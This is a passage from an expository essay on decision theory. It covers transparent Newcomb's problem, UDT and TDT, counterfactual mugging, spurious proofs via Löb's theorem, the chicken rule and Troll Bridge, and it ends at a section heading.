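Setting `test` to "full" gives the full-box version of transparent Newcomb, and setting it to "empty" gives the empty-box version. Suppose an agent in the empty-box version takes one box on seeing it empty and both on seeing it full:

1. The predictor runs the agent on the input "empty".
2. The agent returns "one", so the predictor fills the box.
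3. The agent now receives the input "full" and returns "both".
4. The agent goes home with $1,001,000.

The agent has answered what it would do with an empty box, although there was never an empty box. No step is contradictory, because "empty" is only an input, and the predictor can pass it to the function whether or not it describes the real box. For this agent, only a *second* call with the input "empty" is impossible.

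This is the contrary agent again, which Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* also describes. In the empty-box version it does better than every other agent:

| On seeing full | On seeing empty | Full-box version: wins | Never sees | Empty-box version: wins | Never sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | $1,000,000 | empty | $1,000,000 | empty |
| one | both | $1,000,000 | empty | $1,000 | full |
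| both | one | $0 | full | $1,001,000 | empty |
| both | both | $1,000 | full | $1,000 | full |

In the full-box version, the agents who win $1,000,000 stand in front of a full box and leave $1,000 behind. The best policy in the empty-box version includes a willingness to leave with nothing rather than take $1,000, but an agent with that policy never has to do so.

It also means that nobody can check some of the forecasts. In the full-box version, an agent who finds the box empty may protest that he would have taken only one box if it had been full. Arbital describes a case where many agents make this complaint, but everyone who saw a full box took only that box, and concludes that the complainers are probably wrong about themselves. This inference is weaker than it looks, because only forecasts of one-boxing could be checked. A predictor that filled the box only for the most obvious one-boxers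 would have the same perfect record.

### Choosing the output of a program

In his 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the first description of what became UDT, Wei Dai asks the reader to take the place of a program, S. The program has access to its own code, receives a string X that holds all its memories and observations, and must return a string Y. Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y instead of Z on input X. Most immediately, every program that calls S on X would get Y. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that calls S, or as a list of candidate programs if the agent is unsure which universe it lives in. The agent picks the output that makes those programs run the way it likes best.

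A program S that receives the input "empty" therefore has to find every place where it is called on that input. One is inside the predictor, in a world where the real box ends up full. Dai lets the agent ignore a world only if that world never calls S on that input and does not depend on what S returns for it. The world with the full box fails this test. An agent that updates on "the box is empty" discards that world, which is the only one where taking the empty box earns anything.

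Dai's own example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that starts with $100 and would pay ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse always ends with $100. When the coin lands tails, the predictor still runs the agent on the input "heads", just as the predictor in the empty-box version runs the agent on "empty" and then fills the box. But in counterfactual mugging the coin really does land heads half the time, and the agent that would pay then loses $100, while the empty-box version has no such loss.

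An agent that does not update still uses the evidence, because its observations are inputs that select which answer its policy gives. In another of Dai's examples, a program predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. The best policy puts the chance of red at 1/2 for the first ball, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, just as an agent that updates would.

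The 2009 proposal chose an output only for the input that had arrived. In the discussion of *UDT1.01*, Dai recalls assuming that this would somehow amount to choosing the best overall policy, an assumption he corrected in February 2010. The two methods can give different results when the best answer to one input depends on the answer to another. Suppose a game runs the agent once on "1" and once on "2", and pays only if the answers differ. A program that considers each input separately has no basis for choosing one answer over the other and may well give the same one twice, whereas a program that chooses a whole policy can pick one with two different answers.

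To value an output, Dai's agent has to work out how the predictor's forecast would change with that output. Dai assigned this task to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that nobody knew how to write.

### A box that depends on a digit of pi

In 2010 Gary Drescher found a case where the way that gap is filled matters a great deal. His post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* concerns Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, which tells agents to choose as if they controlled the output of their decision computation and everything that depends on it. Drescher had asked what "depends" means here, and Yudkowsky had answered that computation D depends on computation C if supposing various outputs for C lets us infer new facts about D's output.

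Drescher's predictor uses an infallible simulator to find out whether the agent would take only the large box on seeing $1,000,000 in it. It also picks some enormous number *i* and works out whether the *i*th digit of pi is zero. The agent learns *i* but cannot compute the digit, and so gives zero a probability of 10%. The predictor fills the box if and only if exactly one of these is true:

- the agent would take one box on seeing the money;
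- the digit is zero.

Before looking, the agent should plan to take only one box if it sees the money. This plan gives it a 90% chance of a full box, while planning to take both gives it a 10% chance. If the agent takes both whenever the box is empty, the first plan is worth $900,100 on average and the second $101,000.

The agent now looks and sees that the box is full. It can infer that the digit of pi is not zero if it takes one box, and that the digit is zero if it takes both. Both inferences are sound, so by Yudkowsky's definition the digit depends on the agent's choice, even though nobody can choose a digit of pi. An agent that badly wanted the digit to be zero would therefore take both boxes to make it so.

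Suppose the digit is in fact 7 and the agent takes one box. When this agent considers what would have happened if it had taken both, it can't keep everything else it believes. One of three things must give way:

- **The observation.** The box would have been empty, and the agent would have won $1,000.
- **The prediction.** The simulator would have been wrong, and the agent would have won $1,001,000.
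- **The arithmetic.** The digit would have been zero, and the agent would have won $1,001,000.

The agent's $1,000,000 looks good only compared with the first of these. Requiring consistency does not single out the first, because the agent's program does not in fact return "both", so any story in which it does will be inconsistent somewhere.

Yudkowsky agreed that the observation should change when the agent considers a different choice, and looked for a principle that would produce this result. His preferred principle separates mathematical facts learned by reasoning from those learned by looking at the world. The agent learned by looking into a box that exactly one of the two conditions holds, so its causal diagram should have one arrow from the choice to the contents of the box and another from the digit to the contents. A different choice then changes the contents but not the digit.

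Drescher doubted that the two kinds of knowledge can be separated so neatly. Someone who reads a theorem on an automatic prover's screen has looked at a physical object, but has surely also learned some mathematics. A predictor could also simulate the universe far enough to establish that there is $1,000,000 in the box, and report this to an agent whose eyes are closed. He said that deciding which facts to hold fixed raises the whole problem of counterfactuals again. Yudkowsky admitted that the agent's choice is ultimately as constant as the digit, so changing either makes the model equally inconsistent.

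He then proposed a rule that once anyone has computed the agent's decision, whatever follows from that computation counts as its physical effect. Without a rule like this, he pointed out, a statement of the form "exactly one of these holds" could link a decision to anything, such as the price of fish.

I think the rule gives the right answers, but it looks made to measure, and Yudkowsky himself called it a bit ad hoc.

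 It does at least handle a second case that he had not designed it for.

### Playing chicken with the predictor

In that second case, a predictor truthfully tells an agent that the agent will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma as its opponent, which is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Yudkowsky would defect, since cooperating has no effect on the paper.

Later commenters on *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* noticed that an agent who would cooperate makes the predictor's statement false. A truthful predictor never makes that statement to such an agent, so an agent who hears it and cooperates creates a contradiction. One commenter called this "playing chicken with Omega", the forum's usual name for a perfect predictor, and warned that the agent may turn out to be counterfactual, existing only in a situation that never occurs. Another thought the agent should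 do this anyway, because an agent in that position doesn't matter and can disappear so that the actual one wins. A critic answered that an imagined agent has no say in whether it is imagined. If a predictor tells you that your answer will match some digit of pi, that doesn't let you choose the digit. The reply was that anything in a situation can make it counterfactual, including a decision that someone makes there.

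This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that an agent gains anything by ruling out the situation. The story leaves out what the predictor does with an agent who would cooperate, so we can't compare that outcome with mutual defection. The empty-box version avoids this problem because its rules put $1,000,000 in the box for any agent who would take it even if it were empty.

A more general reason to care about impossible situations came from a 2011 LessWrong discussion. One participant said that when an agent makes a real choice, the possibility it acts on is the one that happens. Another replied that an agent settles how it will make decisions before it knows which situations are impossible, so it has to prepare to act sensibly even in a situation that turns out not to exist. If it were in such a situation, it might not notice the difference. On this view, a decision theory should be based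 on what the agent knows, regardless of whether the agent exists.

Suppose the digit in Drescher's example is 7 and an agent would take both boxes on seeing the money. The agent can never see a full box outside the simulation, but the simulator shows it one, and it would have to compute the digit to find out that its situation is impossible. It therefore should not infer that the situation is possible just because it sees the full box.

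The reason is weaker in the plain empty-box version. An agent that sees an empty box, and knows both that the predictor is perfect and that it will itself take only that box, can immediately work out that something is wrong. The 2011 argument supports planning for the situation in advance, but the agent's doubts begin when it sees the empty box. *Decision theory and the irrelevance of impossible outcomes* includes a related comment that what is "impossible" depends on what one knows. In counterfactual mugging, the $10,000 becomes impossible for the agent only once it learns that the coin has landed heads.

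### Erasing what the agent has seen

Chris Leong thought the question itself needed correcting. In 2018 he discussed Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and takes him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. Arbital treats this problem as having the same structure as transparent Newcomb, with arrival in town in place of the full box.

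If the driver is a perfect predictor, a traveller who never pays cannot reach town. Supposing that he is there contradicts the rules and implies everything, including that he pays and that he doesn't, so it is unclear what the driver predicts about him. Leong added that all impossible situations are therefore logically equivalent. An agent that responded to the situations themselves would have to do the same thing in all of them, whatever the problem.

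Leong's solution was to let the agent respond to a *representation* of the situation. "You are in town" and "the box is empty" may both describe something impossible, but they are different inputs, and any real agent does something on any input, even if it only crashes. The pseudocode above relies on this. Leong also considered a driver who makes a mistake once in 10,000 cases, which would make every situation possible. But an agent may want to treat a fallible predictor differently from a perfect one, so an answer for the first might not apply to the second.

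Leong claimed that it is meaningless to ask what an agent does in an impossible situation. One reader objected that if the input represents the situation, then asking what the agent does on that input is a way to reason about the situation. Whether the question is called "meaningless" seems to make little difference, since both of them would run the same program on the same input.

Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) focuses on the agent's options rather than the predictor. Leong calls a consistent alternative version of the whole story a *raw counterfactual*. If the agent decides differently in such a version, it must have been a different sort of agent all along, and the predictor must have responded to that. When an agent in the full-box version sees the $1,000,000, the only consistent story is the one where it takes a single box. Asking what it *should* do is then trivial,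 because there is no alternative to compare.

Leong makes the question non-trivial by erasing two pieces of information, that the box is full and what the agent will do. Two scenarios are then possible again. An agent who one-boxes sees a full box and wins $1,000,000, and an agent who two-boxes sees an empty one and wins $1,000, so one-boxing is better. The predictor still has to know what a two-boxer would do on seeing a full box, which happens in no consistent scenario, so Leong combines erasure with his earlier idea about inputs.

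The erasure also changes whose winnings count. Leong acknowledges that he switches from counting the winnings of the agent who sees the money to counting those of the agent at the end of the problem, whatever it has seen. A two-boxer will not accept this switch, because someone looking at $1,001,000 wants to know what to do *given* that it is there, and erasure sets that fact aside.

It can also be hard to know how much to erase about how the agent decides. Leong imagines that one-boxers then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while two-boxers choose between nothing and $10 million. If we erase everything, some two-boxers will turn down the $10 million, and two-boxing no longer has a definite value. Leong's solution is to compare policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

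He returned to the subject in November 2019 with *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*. The consistent cases there are an agent who sees a full box and takes only that box, and an agent who sees an empty box. In the version where the predictor tests only what the agent does on seeing a full box, an agent who sees an empty box may take one box or both. A one-boxer may therefore win $1,000,000 or nothing, so the final act alone does not determine the reward, contrary to the assumption in the earlier post. The table of four policies avoids this problem.

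The longest objection to erasure came in the comments on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, from a defender of the slogan that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. This commenter imagined a predictor that cooks you a dinner chosen from the meals it predicts you will eat. The commenter argued that you should be disposed to refuse any meal you dislike, so that it never arrives, even though you would know, if it did arrive, that you were going to eat it. Like the paper opponent, this example needs a further rule. The commenter noted that we must also know what the predictor serves to someone who would eat nothing.

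This commenter holds that the agent really does make the bad dinner impossible, and that the theorist doesn't need to forget anything first. Someone outside the problem can use erasure, but the agent has to judge its options without setting aside what it knows. Talking about inputs doesn't always help either, because an agent may learn what it is about to do from its own reasoning rather than from anything it receives from outside.

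Leong replied that it is odd to speak of making an outcome inconsistent if it was already inconsistent. He also asked which contradictory actions count as options if agents may consider actions that contradict the facts. The commenter answered this well by pointing out that a decision algorithm comes with a fixed list of outputs, and that a robot has a clear set of things it can do even if it can predict which one it will choose. The hard part is saying what would follow from the outputs the algorithm won't give.

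Leong claimed that a criterion for what to erase would solve that part with almost no extra work. The commenter doubted this, since "forgetting" leaves so much unspecified that it hardly simplifies the problem. Leong replied that deontology and virtue ethics also leave a lot unspecified, and that his proposal was at an early stage. That is fair, but it concedes the commenter's point. In the full-box version, we know to erase the sight of the money because we want both one-boxing and two-boxing to be available, and the method gives no reason to want that.

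### Might the agent be the simulation?

The agent who sees the empty box may be a simulation run by the predictor, though everyone so far has assumed it is the real agent. The predictor's first call to the agent is a real event. If a thinking being sees an empty box while that call runs, then the sight does occur, inside the predictor, and there is no contradiction to explain. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* raises this possibility for the open boxes, where the predictor may run a simulation to settle the bet and the agent may be inside it now. This is *indexical uncertainty*, doubt about who or where one is, which can remain even for someone who knows everything else about the world.

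Doubt about whether it is simulated can lead a CDT agent to take only the empty box. Suppose the agent sees an empty box in the empty-box version, thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and cares only about the money the real agent takes home. If it is real, taking one box loses $1,000. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, so the real agent gets at least $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. On average, taking one box gains at least $499,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of being simulated exceeds one in a thousand.

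Neal defends this reading for the original Newcomb problem. He holds that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends on what a process does and not on what it is made of, as functionalists believe, the simulation is conscious and cannot tell its experience from a real person's. CDT then recommends taking one box, as EDT does. Neal grants that some readers will feel this breaks the problem's conditions. He also shows that if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, a participant may do best to choose at random.

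Beyond Newcomb's problem, the reading supports paying in counterfactual mugging, as the comment in *Decision theory and the irrelevance of impossible outcomes* points out. An agent who sees heads may be the simulation that the predictor runs after tails. If so, agreeing to pay $100 earns the real agent $10,000.

But a predictor does not have to contain anyone who could have such doubts. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* points out that it may work out the agent's choice by high-level reasoning, without a complete simulation. Dai's 2009 proposal had already allowed for this, because it treated any program that always gives the same outputs as S as tied to S's choice, even if the program works differently inside. A simulation only has to match the agent's choices. Leong suggested that it could even be an irrational agent with the opposite goals, which reliably picks whatever is worst for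 those goals. If that agent took the empty box, it would probably not be doing so to enrich the person outside.

If the program is simple enough, the predictor can read the line of code that returns "one" when the input is "empty", and fill the box without running the program. No agent, simulated or real, has then seen an empty box, and each policy still wins the sum in the table.

Neal's argument may well hold for people, since it is hard to imagine predicting a reflective person almost perfectly without simulating them. But it does not extend to every program whose code a predictor can read. An agent that knows the predictor only reads code knows that it is not a simulation, so CDT tells it to take both boxes when it sees that the large one is empty. A causal decision theorist can accept this difference between the two kinds of predictor, because only a simulated agent's choice causes the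 box to be full. Anyone who wants the agent to take only the empty box in both cases needs a reason that does not depend on the agent possibly being a simulation.

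## Programs that prove facts about their own choices, 2010 to 2019

A predictor that reads a program's code can work out that the program would take only the empty box, even if nobody ever shows the program an empty box. A program that can read its own code may likewise be able to prove that it will not take one of its options. It still has to compare that option with the others, which means supposing something that contradicts its proof. By 2011, the people developing UDT had run into this problem while trying to replace Dai's unwritten "mathematical intuition" with a search for proofs.

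### Choosing between $5 and $10

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and all it wants is money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, write the problem as two short programs. In outline:

```
def universe():
    if agent() == 10: return 10
    if agent() == 5:  return 5

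def agent():
    spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if agent() == 5 then universe() == x, and
         if agent() == 10 then universe() == y"
    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

Each program has access to its own code and the other's, and *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If the search goes on long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This happens even though one can easily prove that taking $5 pays 5 and taking $10 pays 10, which gives the agent no reason to take the $5.

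The problem starts with the meaning of "if" in the sentences the agent tries to prove, where "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If the agent does not take the $10, then "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0" is true because its first part is false. The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that favours the $5, but such a proof can be derived using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

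### Löb's theorem

People who trust a proof system believe that whatever it proves is true. Löb showed that a system such as Peano Arithmetic (PA) can confirm this about a statement only if it can prove the statement anyway. If PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", PA also proves P. With □P for "PA proves P":

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

The argument uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Logicians can construct such self-referring sentences in PA.

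1. Suppose PA proves L. It then proves "if L is provable, then P". It can also check its own proof of L, so it proves "L is provable". Together these give a proof of P.
2. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
3. By assumption, PA proves "if P is provable, then P". Combining this with step 2, it proves "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L.
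4. PA has now proved L, so by step 1 it proves P.

This means that if PA can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, then PA can prove the claim. This can help programs cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and it plays against a copy of itself. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of the theorem, following Critch, for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is high enough, both copies find the proof.

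### How the agent proves that $10 is worth nothing

The same effect is harmful in the five-and-ten problem. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent searches long enough to find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
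5. P is therefore true if PA proves it. This reasoning uses nothing except the code of the two programs, so PA can carry it out.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This is a *spurious proof*. It validly proves that an action has a bad result, but only because the agent never takes that action. The agent doesn't take the $10, so every statement in the proof is true, and checking the proof again or thinking for longer won't help.

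People don't seem to get stuck like this. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the $10 and asks what would be true if she took the $5. She may conclude something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because the $5 still looks worse. The program's absurd belief is about the better option, and it keeps the program from taking that option.

The program above is slightly biased toward the $5, because it takes the $5 when it finds the right proof and the $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this and consider a fairer agent, which searches for proofs about what its actions pay, shortest first, and takes the better action. This agent takes the $10, since the legitimate proofs are very short. But if we replace the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the legitimate proof gets longer, while the spurious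 one stays about the same length because it can skip the complicated code. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, gave a concrete example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), crediting Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof, which the agent checks and acts on if it is valid. Q looks for a proof of only one statement, that if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it takes any other action it gets at most 5. If Q finds a proof, the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem Q does find one, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10 even though it checked the proof and the proof is valid.

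Vladimir Nesov, who worked with Slepnev on these models, wrote in *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* that Q differs from an ordinary search only in ignoring the natural proofs. Slepnev thought such a search could arise by accident, for instance if a designer decided to look first at actions likely to have short proofs. He also noted that if the complicated branch of the universe returned 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose the right action for the spurious reason. Good results are therefore weak evidence that an agent is reasoning well.

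Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identified the self-knowledge that the spurious argument needs. In step 2, the agent reasons that if a proof exists, it will act on that proof. An agent that uses the first payoff it can prove for each action must know its search order to reason this way. It has to know that if there is a proof that $10 pays 0, it comes before any proof that $10 pays something else. If the agent could always reason this way, it could also prove that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

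No real program can be certain that its hardware works, but Demski and Garrabrant think this doubt often doesn't solve these problems. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case. Doubt also gives the untaken action a probability above zero, but doesn't make the agent's beliefs about that action sensible. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to turn out terribly, because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things. An agent that always goes left for this reason has made a mistake, even though all its conditional probabilities are well defined.

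### Playing chicken with a proof system

Nesov found a remedy in April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." An agent following this rule first checks whether it can prove that it will *not* take some action, and if it can, it takes that action at once. The rule became known as *playing chicken with the universe*, or the chicken rule.

Slepnev put it at the start of the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). He gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given statement has a proof in a formal system S, such as PA. The agent works in three steps:

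1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff such that S proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose this agent faces the original Newcomb problem, with the predictor written as a program that calls the agent. If S proved that the agent does not take one box, then by step 1 the agent would immediately take one box, and S would have proved something false. So if S is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, it cannot prove that the agent will not take one box. By the same reasoning, it cannot prove that the agent will not take both.

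Suppose S proves a silly payoff, such as "if the agent takes one box, it gets $42". From the predictor's code, S can also prove "if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000". These payoffs are incompatible, so S would prove that the agent does not take one box, which a sound S cannot prove. Each action therefore has exactly one provable payoff, the sensible one, and the agent takes one box.

The rule also blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. If PA proved that taking $10 pays 0, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, because PA can prove that taking $10 pays 10. Under the rule, the agent would then take the $10 and get 10. A proof of P would therefore make P false, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails, because it requires PA to prove that if P is provable, P is true.

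The chicken rule forces the contradiction in a very pure form. An agent that follows it takes an action if it finds a proof that it won't, so if the proof system is sound, there is no such proof for the agent to find. The proof system is in the same position as the truthful predictor in the story of the paper opponent, which could not make its statement to an agent who would falsify it.

In the empty-box version of transparent Newcomb, a predictor fills the box for an agent that would take it empty, but here nobody rewards the agent for its threat. The benefit is that the agent can suppose, without contradicting anything it can prove, that it takes each of its actions. It needs this ability in any decision problem, even one without a predictor. As long as the system is sound, the agent never has to carry out the threat.

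Benson-Tilsen proved that no other method works for one class of agents. These agents have an oracle and know the order of their own search. For each action, they go through a list of possible payoffs and store the first one they can prove. If PA proves that the agent does not take an action, every payoff for that action is provable, and the agent stores whichever comes first on the list. Otherwise it stores the true payoff. If the list for the $10 bill starts with 0 and the list for the $5 bill starts with 5, the agent takes the $5.

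If every list starts with the best possible payoff, any action that the agent provably won't take appears to have that payoff. The agent would then take that action or another that it also believes yields the maximum. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen shows that no other order guarantees the best available action when all one knows is which actions and payoffs are possible. The theorem assumes that the payoff depends only on the agent's action and, importantly, that PA can prove each action's actual payoff.

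Benson-Tilsen had reservations about the rule. It makes an agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he did not know whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep it. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version tells the agent to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only make the action's probability infinitely small.

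The rule also doesn't help when there are no payoffs to prove. Slepnev's agent is then supposed to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". He accepted that this happens in many games between players with different payoffs and did not claim to have a good answer for them.

Slepnev also conceded that he couldn't say exactly what makes a conditional silly. Readers suggested that "if P then Q" is silly when the shortest way to prove it is to prove that P is false. He answered that one could adjust the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, which would allow the spurious proofs again. Another reader proposed assuming that every agent has a small chance of being replaced by one that acts at random. Slepnev agreed that this works in Newcomb's problem if the real agent and the predictor's copy are always replaced together, but thought the assumption too strong. The chicken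 rule avoids these difficulties because it prevents spurious proofs without having to define them.

### Two attempts at a general theory

In 2014 and 2015, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, tried to turn these ideas into a general definition of the best action. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), they set out one approach based on graphs and another based on proofs, and found neither satisfactory.

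The graphs are like the causal diagrams that CDT uses, with added arrows for logical dependence. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program, the graph has a node for the output of their shared algorithm, with an arrow to each player's move. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in Fourny's version, where a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate and gives each player 2, while setting it to "defect" means they get 1 each, so the agent cooperates.

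This works once someone has drawn the graph, but nobody knows how to get the graph from a description of the world. That would require recognising when two physical processes run the same algorithm, even if one is written in another programming language or disguised. Partial copies are harder still. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the right graph, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 plus 0.2 × 3, or 1.4. But to draw that graph, one must already know that the opponent's move depends in this way on the agent's algorithm and a random event. Soares and Fallenstein also had no rule for how a change at the agent's node should affect programs that merely tend to agree with the agent, such as other players who rely on a rough model of it.

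The second approach does not use the graph. The world is itself a program that contains the agent, so proving what follows from the agent's output includes finding any copies of the agent. The procedure starts with the best outcome and checks, for each action in turn, whether PA proves that the action leads to it. If it finds no proof for any action, it moves to the next-best outcome. It returns the first action for which it finds a proof. In the game between copies, it finds no proof that either action yields a payoff of 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

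Because the search starts with the best outcome, the chicken rule is in effect built in. Suppose the agent is the procedure, and PA proves that it won't take some action. PA then also proves that this action leads to the best outcome. The procedure therefore returns either that action, which would contradict the proof, or another action that really leads to the best outcome. So the agent gets the best outcome that it can prove.

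This protection disappears when the procedure evaluates *another* program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a program that always returns Low. This program does not play chicken, so PA can prove that it doesn't return Med, and therefore also proves "if it returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the procedure considers Med before High, it identifies Med as the program's best option.

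Anyone who wants to say what an agent *should have done* runs into this failure, including a decision theorist judging the agent from outside. In the longer version of their work, Soares and Fallenstein ask whether the question makes sense for such a simple program, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. Even if it wouldn't, a program that runs a long calculation and then returns Low poses the same problem if PA can prove that it does, and we would need a principled way to tell that program from an agent.

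They also describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which the procedure reasons correctly but does badly. A person and a proof-searching agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person can't follow the agent's reasoning in detail but knows that it is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. The agent wins only $1 despite being the better predictor, and the person wins $9 because he could rely on the agent to predict his choice.

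### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule works only if the proof system is sound, and PA cannot prove its own soundness. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot even prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Sam Eisenstat used this limitation in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* to construct a purely mathematical example against the idea that short proofs can pick out the sensible conditionals. Abram Demski retold the example as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019).

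An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the first version, this means that the agent's logic is inconsistent.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses, and PA is consistent | +10 |
| The agent stays off the bridge | 0 |
| The agent crosses, and PA is inconsistent | −10 |

Hardly anyone doubts that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent looks for proofs of what each action pays and takes the one with the highest provable payoff. It reasons in PA as follows:

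1. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Given its code, it does this only if PA has proved that crossing pays +10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for something the agent actually does, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10.
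6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing pays −10.

The agent also proves that staying off the bridge pays 0, so it stays off. In Demski's view, the decision is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because such an agent can never prove that its logic is consistent. But the agent ought to be unsure whether the bridge would blow up, and instead it is strangely certain, reasoning as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

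Demski shows that a probabilistic agent fails too. This agent is certain of whatever is provable. If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses, which is its version of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays put if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If it is provable that crossing pays −10, the agent expects −10 from crossing, so it would cross only under the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. As before, a proof that crossing pays −10 would make it true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and the agent doesn't cross.

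With a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 minus 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. The agent never does this calculation, because it has proved that crossing ends in an explosion. It would still not cross if the explosion cost only a millionth of a dollar. The argument applies to any agent that accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one, even if the agent is not logically perfect.

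Experience doesn't help if the agent still trusts proofs. Making it cross at random now and then won't teach it that crossing is safe, because random exploration is also a dumb reason for crossing, and the appropriate troll punishes it. Demski reports that an agent with learned beliefs about mathematics may cross successfully many times, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. A simple learning program that does no logical reasoning will keep crossing if it starts out confident enough that crossing is a good idea.

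Exploration can mislead an agent even without a troll. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that applies for a job as a security guard and is interviewed by someone who can read its code. Stealing once at random might benefit the agent, since the interviewer can't foresee it or may not care about a single lapse. But if the agent had a policy of stealing, it wouldn't get the job. The agent wants to know what happens when others can predict its action, but exploration shows what happens when nobody expects it.

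Demski compares his case to a standard objection to EDT, the smoking lesion, in which a brain lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual account, an EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Similarly, the agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence that its logic is inconsistent.

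One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning could sound quite sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which only an inconsistent reasoner could do, so I had better not cross. Demski agreed that this reasoning is not obviously pathological, but denied that it is obviously sane. He argued that a chess player considering a move should not assume that she must have gone mad to play it and will therefore play badly afterwards. She has to work out where the move leads before she can judge whether it is mad, or she might avoid a good move merely because she avoids it.

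Demski's reply is convincing against the probabilistic agent, which has no independent reason to expect disaster. It is weaker against the agent that acts only on proofs, since that agent would need a broken logic to cross. Benson-Tilsen's theorem still holds, because it applies only when PA can prove each action's actual payoff, and PA cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

Without the chicken rule, an agent of this kind can prove that it won't take some action, and spurious proofs return. With the rule, it takes a rejected action only in situations where its own reasoning has failed. The agent then treats those situations as what would happen if it took the action, and the troll has arranged for them to be bad. *Troll Bridge* leaves open whether this is a reason to look for a full theory of counterlogicals or whether the problem is too hard, so that any reasoning agent will be vulnerable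 to something like it.

### An open problem in 2019, and since

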